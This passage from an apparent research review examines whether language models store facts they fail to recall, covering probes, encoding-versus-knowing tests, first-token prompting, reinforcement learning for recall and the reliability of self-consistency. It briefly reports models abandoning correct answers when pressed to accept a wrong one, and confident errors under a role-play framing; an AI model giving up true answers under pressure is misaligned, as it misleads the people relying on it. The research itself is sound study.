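These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. The probe led in all three models and all four relations, and K rules out the explanation that the probe only recognised familiar questions. But a 40% gap between a trained probe and an untrained output score does not mean that the models know 40% more than they can express.

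### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have repeated the K measurement on models with more than 9 billion parameters. *Revealing economic facts* covered larger models and a reasoning model, but did not compare hidden states with output scores such as P(True). Several other studies test parts of the claim on different tasks.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them invalid, followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, but the difference between its logits for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. The model favoured "YES" too strongly, so requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

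This bias can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because P(True) ranks candidates by the difference between the logits for "A" and "B", and adding a constant to every difference doesn't change the order. The size of the probe's lead over the logits is still relevant. It fell from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.010 in the 4-billion one and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. Part of the decline occurred because the largest model's logits already scored 0.980, which left little room to improve. But the lead also fell as a share of the distance between the logits' score and a perfect score, from 67% to 40%. The logic task supplied all the necessary information in the prompt, so the result may not apply to facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights.

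On multiple-choice tests of knowledge, probes have little or no advantage over the model's own output. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the correct option from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On three sets of science and medical questions, the probes' accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the models' own. The direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed from labelled questions was 3.4 to 26.0 points less accurate than the best output score in all 36 comparisons, across 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters and three knowledge benchmarks. Labelled training data therefore does not guarantee that an internal score will be more accurate than an output score. However, because these tests show the model the correct answer among the options, they can't detect knowledge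 that is hidden only because the model fails to generate the answer.

The exceptions are mainly tests of misconceptions and bias. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues' probes were about 20 points more accurate than the models. Armstrong and colleagues' direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction based on the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of the accuracy, so most of the signal came from the answer text. Park and colleagues' largest gain, 29.3 points for Llama on questions about age stereotypes, may also come partly from the labels. About half of the questions in that benchmark have "undetermined" as the correct answer, which Llama seldom chose. A probe could learn from the labels to choose it more often.

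The evidence for a gap is better for facts that are rare in the training data, but the measurements are hard to compare. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. On multiple-choice questions about names that occurred only once in that data, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 54% and the one with 32 billion scored 68%. A probe scored 84% at both sizes. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode rare facts that they fail to express, and that the gap narrows as the models get larger.

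The probe's score is not an accuracy on the same four-option task, so the difference between 84% and 54% does not itself measure hidden knowledge. Ye and colleagues therefore compare how each measure ranks the test conditions. However, the probe's scores ranged only from 72% to 87% across frequent and rare names, so a small change could move a condition several places. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that exposure to the data also matters, because in its experiments with synthetic facts, the gap between generating and verifying was robust only within a certain range of exposure.

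Whether the gap widens as models improve may depend on which gap a tester measures. *UQ* (2025) found that, on very hard questions, more capable models improved faster at verifying answers than at producing them. This is consistent with the evidence that probes lose their advantage as models grow, because both abilities are visible in the output. But if a tester compares a probe only with generated answers, more knowledge could look hidden as models improve, even if P(True) would reveal it.

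Reasoning before answering can also bring out facts that a model rarely states when it answers directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions about the same four relations, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers to more of the questions within 100 samples. In a separate test, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 55.4% with this filler and 45.7% without reasoning. The filler contained no facts, so the extra correct answers must have come from the model's weights, apart from any lucky guesses. The experiment used no probe, so it cannot show whether hidden states would have revealed those answers. But it needed only finished answers, so a tester can repeat it on any model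 whose reasoning can be switched off.

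## Testing for stored facts that a model cannot recall

If a model gives an answer in one setting but not in another, the fact is probably in its weights, unless the model guessed or inferred the answer the first time. A tester can therefore look for stored facts that a model fails to recall just by asking it questions, even if the model is closed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test each fact both in a passage like one the model probably saw in training and in ordinary questions.

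### Encoded facts and known facts

One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. The article mentions Love and Money before Paterson, so the band is the subject of the fact and Paterson is the object. A direct question asks for the object, and a reversed question asks for the subject.

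The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second model grades the answers:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Partly correct answers and answers that can't be graded are left out. The two definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two training-like prompts.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four of the ordinary questions.

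The first training-like prompt is the article's opening text, cut off just before Paterson's name for the model to continue. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. Both prompts mention the year, the city and the other three founders. The ordinary questions give much less context. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and each pair has one question with wording close to the article's and one that is conversational.

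Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" for any reasoning the model writes before it answers. They switch it off when they test encoding, because a model could otherwise work out an answer it had not stored. They test knowledge both with and without it. This gives five profiles, shown here with the Love and Money example and the share of all facts in each profile for two models:

| Profile | Names Paterson after the passage? | Answers all four questions? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
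|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A fact can end up in the last profile because the model inferred the answer from other facts, guessed correctly, or had stored the fact but neither training-like prompt brought it out. For every model, under 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, so the two prompts seem to miss few of the facts a model can readily recall.

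### The experiment

The test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the six prompts above and multiple-choice versions of the four ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and used Google Search to look for alternative answers. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed these checks.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 GPT, Gemini and Gemma models, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Profiling one frontier model costs about $500. The encoding test doesn't require access to weights or token probabilities, but it works only on models that let users turn thinking off, which excludes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

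GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98.1%. The paper's introduction states that these models fail to recall 25–33% of facts without thinking, while its results section gives 26–34% for facts that are encoded but not directly recalled. The profiles above support the second range, because the two middle rows total 33.7% for GPT-5 and 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. With thinking, GPT-5 still failed to recall 12.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 10.9%.

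The paper also states that thinking recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model doesn't directly know. The range calculated from its detailed results is 42–64% for the seven models trained to think. For facts that were not encoded, the paper reports 5–15%, 5–20% and less than 20% in different places, and the same calculation gives 4–19%. These last figures are imprecise for the strongest models because they left few facts unencoded, only about 40 in the case of Gemini 3 Pro.

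In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded more facts and directly recalled a larger share of the facts they encoded. Encoding rose from 14% of facts in the model with 1 billion parameters to 76% in the one with 27 billion. Across the four model sizes, direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts to 24%, 37% and 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models do not necessarily recall facts better. Recall failures did rise from 13% to 32% of all facts, but a model can only have a recall failure on a fact it encodes, so this figure tends to rise with encoding.

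### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if one of two prompts works but as known only if all four questions do. Calderon and colleagues chose this difference deliberately, because a single success is evidence of storage, whereas robust knowledge should not depend on the wording. But it produces a gap even if the model does equally well on every prompt. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six prompts, independently. Then:

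P(encoded) = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

P(known) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

About 34% of the facts would be encoded but not known, the same share as for GPT-5, even though the passage gave this model no advantage. In practice, this effect is smaller because a model that passes one prompt for a fact is more likely to pass the others.

Much of the measured gap comes from the reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for 65% of the facts it encoded, but it passed both direct questions for 83%. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the gap would fall from 35% to 17% of encoded facts. A fairer comparison would also use the same rule to test for encoding and knowing, for example by requiring the model to succeed on both training-like prompts for the first and both direct questions for the second.

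The passage may also help a model infer the answer. A model that associates Paterson with Glasgow bands of the 1980s could name him after reading about the city, the year and his bandmates, even if it had never stored who founded Love and Money. To reduce this risk, Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the passage, used a selection prompt that excludes easily guessed answers, and turned thinking off. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passage alone is usually not enough to reveal the answer, but a larger model knows more related facts from which to infer it. Passages about events after a model's training data ends would be a good control, because the model could get those answers right only by inferring or guessing.

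Other checks support the measurements themselves:

- Encoding stayed close to saturation in the frontier models even with a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.5, and more than 10% of facts still required thinking.
- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- With eight samples per question, the share of questions passed was stable to within about half a percentage point.
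- The researchers reviewed 237 facts on which all the frontier models they checked had failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. In a further sample of 50 difficult facts, they found three errors.

None of these checks removes the difference between "at least one" and "all". Raising the threshold for every prompt makes it harder to pass all four questions, so it would tend to widen that difference.

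Calderon and colleagues also conclude that phrasing is not a factor, because none of their 104 tests found a statistically significant difference between the article-like and conversational wordings. However, these tests compared overall success rates, so they would miss offsetting changes like those found in the paraphrase studies.

### Rare facts, reversed questions and multiple choice

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages (popular facts) with facts from the least viewed fifth (rare facts). Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. They take this as evidence that rare facts are mainly hard to recall rather than missing.

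This is true of the number of errors, but it doesn't show that rarity affects recall more strongly than storage. Encoding failures were 11 times as common for rare facts as for popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), whereas failures of direct recall were only 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%). The difference in encoding looks small partly because both encoding rates are close to 100% (94.5% and 99.5%).

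Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reversed questions for 74%. This comparison applies the same rule to both directions, so the difference between "at least one" and "all" cannot explain the gap. The training-like prompts ask for the same answer as the direct questions, which could favour the direct questions, but the pattern remained when the researchers included facts that were not encoded.

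On multiple-choice questions with four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. A model can apparently recognise "Love and Money" as the answer in cases where it can't produce the name. This suggests that the asymmetry, which earlier work called the reversal curse, isn't a failure to learn the association in both directions, as that work often proposed.

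However, a model can also answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating options. One reversed question about Paterson mentions the band Friends Again and also lists it as an option, which a model can rule out without knowing anything about Paterson. In the direct version, two of the wrong options are former members of Friends Again, so a model that knows the band's line-up can rule out both. A correct answer therefore does not always show that the model has stored the fact being tested.

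*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). Exact-match accuracy on trivia questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly. This is weaker evidence because the benchmarks cover different facts, and exact-match accuracy can also fall if a model starts phrasing its answers differently.

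### How thinking helps recall

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the difference between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps a model answer correctly. Thinking could make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

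More varied answers would make it more likely that at least one of eight is correct, but less likely that nearly all are. Both became more likely in the models trained to think, which rules out variety as the main explanation. The Gemma models with at least 4 billion parameters had no such training and were only prompted to write a chain of thought. They showed the pattern expected from more varied answers, so prompting a model to reason may not have the same effect as training it to.

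The evidence that thinking retrieves facts instead of inferring them is less direct. Thinking recovered a much larger share of encoded facts than of unencoded ones, but the unencoded facts are probably harder in other ways too. Some of the recovered facts may have narrowly failed the first test and passed the second by chance. To estimate how many, a tester could repeat the four questions without letting the model think and count how many failed facts now pass.

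Part of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on what the model writes, since replacing the reasoning with a meaningless repeated phrase also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that the model did better with the repeated phrase than with a single copy, so the benefit was not just due to being in reasoning mode. The benefit of this filler grew with its length up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined, and never matched that of real reasoning.

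The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed any statement that linked the answer to the question. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off, which recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. So a model may recall the bassist of Love and Money more easily after listing what it knows about the Glasgow music scene. But it can also invent such facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

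### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer but can't start it, giving it the first token may be enough for it to produce the rest. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this in October on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They began the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let greedy decoding continue. The main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the first token of a one-token answer is the whole answer.

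Giving each model the correct first token of the answer corrected 22% to 49% of its errors on three sets of English questions. It also made some correct answers wrong, but every model gained at least three times as many correct answers as it lost. Random first tokens lowered accuracy in every model. Plausible but wrong first tokens also lowered accuracy in the two Llama models tested with them.

These corrections do not show that the model had stored the answers. A model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" if its reply is made to begin with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct and wrong first tokens on questions where none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the correct answer. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and tested the model on each question once with the correct first token and once with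 the first token of the partner question's answer. The main comparison covers cases where the model had originally given the two tokens probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

Both tokens changed most of the answers, and the wrong one did so slightly more often. The difference was in how confidently the model continued, measured by the average entropy of its token probabilities:

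| Model | Questions | More confident after the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,332 | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,845 | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% |

Chance would give 50%. If a model recognised the correct start on some questions and was at chance on the rest, these figures would mean that it recognised the correct start on 20% to 33% of the questions. This supports the view that some of the corrections are more than guesses based on the answer's type and first letters.

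This result doesn't show that the model knew the specific fact, because the wrong token came from an unrelated question. The model might complete "P" with a city it associates with the Olympics, and the wrong token with a city it doesn't. It would then be more confident about Paris even if it didn't know which city hosted the 1900 Games. A stricter test would use the first token of another host city, such as London, as the wrong token.

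The models also could make little use of this signal on their own. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried first tokens beginning with each of the 26 letters and ten digits. The resulting answers included a correct one for 64% of questions, but choosing among them by probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's own first character was wrong, it was more confident continuing from the correct character than from its own in only 40% of cases.

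Sok and colleagues also found that when Llama-3.1-8B sampled 16 chains of thought, at least one was right for 77% of the errors that the first token corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They describe having at least one correct chain as the criterion that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts, but that criterion requires the model to answer correctly more than half the time without thinking. One success in 16 is much easier to achieve, and some of these successes may be guesses.

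This experiment has advantages over probing because it needs no training and the model must write the rest of the answer itself. It also suggests that many failures occur when the model chooses the first token. The test requires an interface that lets the tester begin the model's reply, and comparing matched tokens also requires token probabilities.

### Training a model to recall its own rare answers

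Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward, so it may turn a correct answer that a model gives only occasionally into its usual answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, May 2026) applied this method to factual questions. The models gave short answers without reasoning, and a grader assigned 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. The researchers removed test questions about the same fact as a training question, so the models could not learn the test answers during training.

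For each training question, the model wrote five answers, and the method scored each one relative to the others. If only one of the five was correct, it got a score of about +2 and each wrong answer got about −0.5. If all five were correct or all five were wrong, every score was zero, and those scores didn't change the model. The reward didn't reveal the right answer, so the model had to produce it at least once before training could make it more likely.

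Accuracy with greedy decoding changed as follows:

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Training the models directly on the correct answers helped much less on the first two sets. The models made no real gain on SimpleQA, where they were almost never right at first and so seldom earned a reward. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%.

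Yang and colleagues then used 128 samples per question from the original models to examine which errors the training had corrected. On Natural Questions, the trained models corrected about 52% of the errors for which 9 to 16 of these samples were right, and 6% to 13% of the errors for which none were. The original models did almost as well as the trained ones when both had 256 attempts per question, so the training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce occasionally.

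The most useful training questions were those the models had never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone achieved 83% of the full improvement on average. Training on an equally large set of questions that the models usually answered correctly achieved only 31%. A model may still be able to produce a correct answer that didn't appear in 128 samples, since an answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of not appearing. Training makes five attempts at each question in each of eight passes through the data, so such an answer has about a 33% chance of appearing at least once, even if its probability doesn't rise during training.

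Grading errors may have inflated the measured improvement. Yang and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with human ones on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader accepted 45 answers from before training and 59 from after, a rise of 14 points, while people accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The grader never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected more correct answers from before training than from after. The trained models may have answered more clearly, which would explain some of the apparent gain in recall, though samples this small give only a rough estimate.

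*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) provides a clearer example of this problem. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason before answering trivia questions. Accuracy rose by 27.1 points when measured by exact match, but by only 9.9 points on a more lenient measure that first extracts the answer from the reply. Much of the exact-match increase therefore came from changes in the form of the answers. The trained model often stated the correct answer earlier in its reasoning, but the reasoning was not visibly better.

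The experiment by Yang and colleagues adds to the evidence from hidden states because the trained models produced the missing answers themselves, whereas a probe only scores answers that someone supplies. But like a probe, these models learned from thousands of questions with known answers, and they may have learned to make better guesses. A tester could check this by asking about events that happened after the original model's training data ends. If accuracy rose on those questions too, some of the improvement on other questions would come from better guessing.

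## What consistency says about correctness

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make correct answers more frequent, which required a grader to mark the correct ones. In their 2024 survey, Liang and colleagues propose more broadly that greater consistency in itself tends to improve accuracy, a hypothesis they call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness".

### From mostly true text to mostly correct answers

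Liang and colleagues argue in three steps:

1. Training text is mostly true, because developers clean it to match accepted knowledge, although some errors remain.
2. A trained model represents this text only vaguely, as probabilities. Making the model more consistent reduces the vagueness and strengthens whatever the text supports, including its errors.
3. Since the text contains more truth than error, accuracy rises on balance.

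They exclude questions outside the training data, such as unfamiliar puzzles. Majority voting over sampled chains of thought raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 17.9 percentage points, which supports the hypothesis.

But training on true text does not guarantee that a model's most frequent answer is usually correct, and majority voting raises accuracy only if it is. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 samples then returns that answer about 85% of the time. Voting raises accuracy from 54% to 64% if the more frequent answer is correct for 70% of the questions, but lowers it from 46% to 36% if that answer is correct for only 30%.

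Common misconceptions are one case where a model's most frequent answer is wrong. If 30 pages repeat a myth and 10 correct it, a model that reproduces these proportions gives the myth 75% of the time, and a more consistent model gives it nearly always. The training text as a whole could still be 99% true. The hypothesis allows for such exceptions, but consistency is unlikely to help when most of the test questions are about misconceptions.

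There may be too little text about a rare fact for a model to learn it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors arise in pretraining wherever a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, and that most benchmarks then reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure English poet might often guess "London" as the birthplace because many English poets were born there. Making the model more consistent would lead it to guess "London" every time, even if every sentence in the training text were true.

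In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) put 3,000 questions to 26 models, all released by early 2024. The questions were about future events and invented people, so they fell outside the training data. To measure the consistency of an answer, they asked the question again in 20 multiple-choice versions, each offering the original answer, three alternatives and "unsure". The score was the share of versions in which the model chose its original answer. Larger models declined to answer more often, but when they did answer, they repeated their made-up answers more consistently. Liang and colleagues reasonably exclude such questions, but a tester often cannot tell which questions fall outside a closed model's training data.

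### What a consistent answer is worth

Suppose a model answers consistently on 90% of the facts it knows and on 30% of those it doesn't. If it knows a share k of all the facts tested, then:

P(known | consistent) = 0.9k / (0.9k + 0.3(1 − k))

If a model answers consistently on 90% of the facts it knows and 30% of those it doesn't, the probability that it knows a fact it answers consistently depends on how many facts it knows overall. If it knows 500 of 1,000 facts, it answers consistently on 450 known and 150 unknown ones, so the probability is 0.75. If it knows only 100, the counts are 90 and 270, and the probability falls to 0.25. A tester who calibrates a consistency score on popular facts and then applies it to rare ones, fewer of which the model knows, will therefore trust too many answers.

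If a model answers consistently on 90% of the facts it knows and 30% of the facts it doesn't, a consistent answer multiplies the odds that it knows the fact by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Making the model more consistent can reduce this ratio. If the two rates rise to 95% and 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.6. If the model knows half the facts, the probability that it knows one it answers consistently is then only 0.61.

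Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. Individual models tended to be more consistent on their correct answers than on their wrong ones, but the models that were most consistent when right were also the most consistent when wrong. Across the 26 models, the correlation between consistency when right and consistency when wrong was 0.81 with no examples in the prompt and 0.78 with four. It fell to 0.51 when the examples included "unsure" answers. A model's overall consistency is therefore a poor guide to whether its consistent answers can be trusted.

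More recent data allow an estimate of the ratio. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 course participants had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. These are some of the results on GPQA Diamond, with the ratio calculated from the published figures:

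| Model | Correct majority answers | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Correct among those | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1's answers were the most consistent, but their consistency was the weakest indicator of correctness. The chance of a correct answer was 48% overall and rose to only 52% when at least 80% of the samples matched.

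Some of this agreement came from GPT-4.1 favouring certain option letters regardless of content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the model's majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of them. A few questions also appeared to be ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. The pattern was similar in a smaller check on Claude models, where 36% of Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers and 20% of Sonnet 4.6's were wrong.

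### Errors that repeat

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to examine why wrong answers agree. For each question, they estimated from other runs how often GPT-4.1 models chose each wrong answer. They then simulated independent samples at those rates and compared the simulated agreement with the observed agreement in runs where the majority was wrong. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. It reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models.

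The unexplained part of the agreement for GPT-4.1 may reflect differences between the participants' prompts, because letting the preferences vary from run to run more than accounted for it. A stable favourite among the wrong answers to each question is enough to explain most of the agreement, and drawing more samples from the same prompt will only confirm that favourite.

Other detection methods also have trouble with self-consistent errors, which every sample repeats. When Tan and colleagues tested several methods, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. That drop was almost inevitable, because they selected the errors for agreement between samples. The result for probes is more informative. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones,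 so the hidden states still carried some sign of the error.

Adding a probe on a second model that read the first model's answer improved detection of self-consistent errors in all eight of these comparisons, by about 1 to 8 points. The second model may know the correct answer, so the added probe is a good way to find errors but doesn't show what the first model knows.

A second model can also share the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. Still, agreement between two models is not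 independent confirmation if they learned from similar text.

A model can even make a confident error about a fact it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy reply and five samples. They then put a short passage before each question and looked for wrong greedy answers. One passage was a child's request for help with a school project, and the other described two students taking a hard test.

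The researchers chose the certainty threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still had certainty above this threshold. Many of these confident errors occurred with both passages. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Some errors in the second setting may be role-play, because the passage describes Bob as the weaker student, who only needs to pass. The child's request gives no such reason to answer badly. In both settings, the model was certain within one prompt but would have contradicted itself across prompts. Repeated sampling would not reveal such an error, but asking the question without the passage would.

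### Related facts and misleading context

A model that only guesses that Michael Jordan played basketball can pass a paraphrase test, but it would probably fail if asked which team he played for or when he won his titles. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, built a score on such related questions. For a target fact with m neighbouring facts, it is:

score = p(target) × [p(1) × p(2) × … × p(m)]^(1/m)

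where each p is the share of samples that are correct. If a model always answers the target correctly and answers four neighbours correctly in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of samples, the score is 0.36^(1/4) ≈ 0.77. A single neighbour that the model never answers correctly reduces the score to zero. The score also requires the correct answers, so it measures accuracy on related questions as well as consistency.

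The dataset has 2,000 facts with an average of 7.84 neighbours each. Xu and colleagues took the target facts that each of four models had answered with perfect consistency and added misleading context. In one test, other agents in a simulated conversation either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about a wrong candidate. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 19 points for the 35% of facts with the highest scores, and by 23 to 29 points for the 35% with the lowest. Related questions therefore distinguish facts that look equally well known under repeated sampling. Popularity could explain part of the difference, since a model is likely to know more neighbours of a famous subject, so it is best to compare facts of similar popularity.

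The size of the drop depends heavily on the context. In a pilot study, Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 samples, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% with misleading context. In the main test with simulated agents, the same model was still 71% accurate even on its low-scoring facts.

An answer that changes under pressure also doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Asking Qwen3-30B to reconsider reduced its loss on low-scoring facts from 29 to 16 points. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied this recovery in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They started with facts that a model gave correctly when asked in two wordings, then pressed it for up to four turns to accept a particular wrong answer. When it gave in, they saved the conversation and tested several continuations from that point.

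Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 facts, and a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 62 of 67. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama was correct on only 8% of the abandoned facts and DeepSeek on all of them. In a fresh conversation, Llama was correct on 89% and DeepSeek on 87%. The prompts for these two tests also differed in wording, but a controlled comparison with identical final questions confirmed the effect for Llama. It answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full conversation and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced that conversation.

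Starting a new conversation did not generally help models recall facts they had abandoned under pressure. Across 87 such facts, six hosted models gave 79 correct answers in the same conversation and 75 in a new one. Testing under pressure therefore mixes how easily a model gives up an answer with whether it can still recall it, and a tester needs a follow-up question to separate the two.

### Neutral context

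Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, use context that gives the model no reason to change its answer. They put a sentence on the same topic before the question, chosen so that it neither supports nor contradicts any answer. For example, a tester could write "Many athletes try several sports at school" before asking which sport Jordan played. Cross-contextual consistency, or C3, compares the answers with and without such sentences:

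C3 = 1 − D(answers to the plain question, answers with added sentences)

where D is the distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues drew 30 samples per question in each condition. They tested 26 models, 16 of them on all six benchmarks. These are the average AUROC scores of the 16 models for separating correct answers from wrong ones:

| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | C3 |
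|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics questions | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (facts in long texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

C3 outperformed paraphrasing by 5 to 9 points and repeated sampling by 2 to 8. Wu and colleagues think paraphrasing did worse partly because some rewordings change the question's meaning. Adding a sentence avoids this problem because the question stays the same. A carefully checked set of paraphrases might narrow the gap.

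C3 measures whether the added sentence shifts a model's answers, not whether the answers agree with each other. A model that splits its answers evenly between "basketball" and "baseball" both with and without the sentence has a distance of zero and a perfect score. In practice, random variation between samples will lower this score somewhat, but a tester should still report how much the answers agree within each condition.

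Wu and colleagues also sort questions by average C3 and average accuracy. They call a question "mastered" if both are high, "brittle" if only accuracy is high, "unlearned" if both are low, and "biased" if only C3 is high. The "biased" group contains the consistent errors. The boundaries are the medians across all questions, so "mastered" means only that the models scored higher on both measures than they did on a typical question.

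### Reading the three measures together

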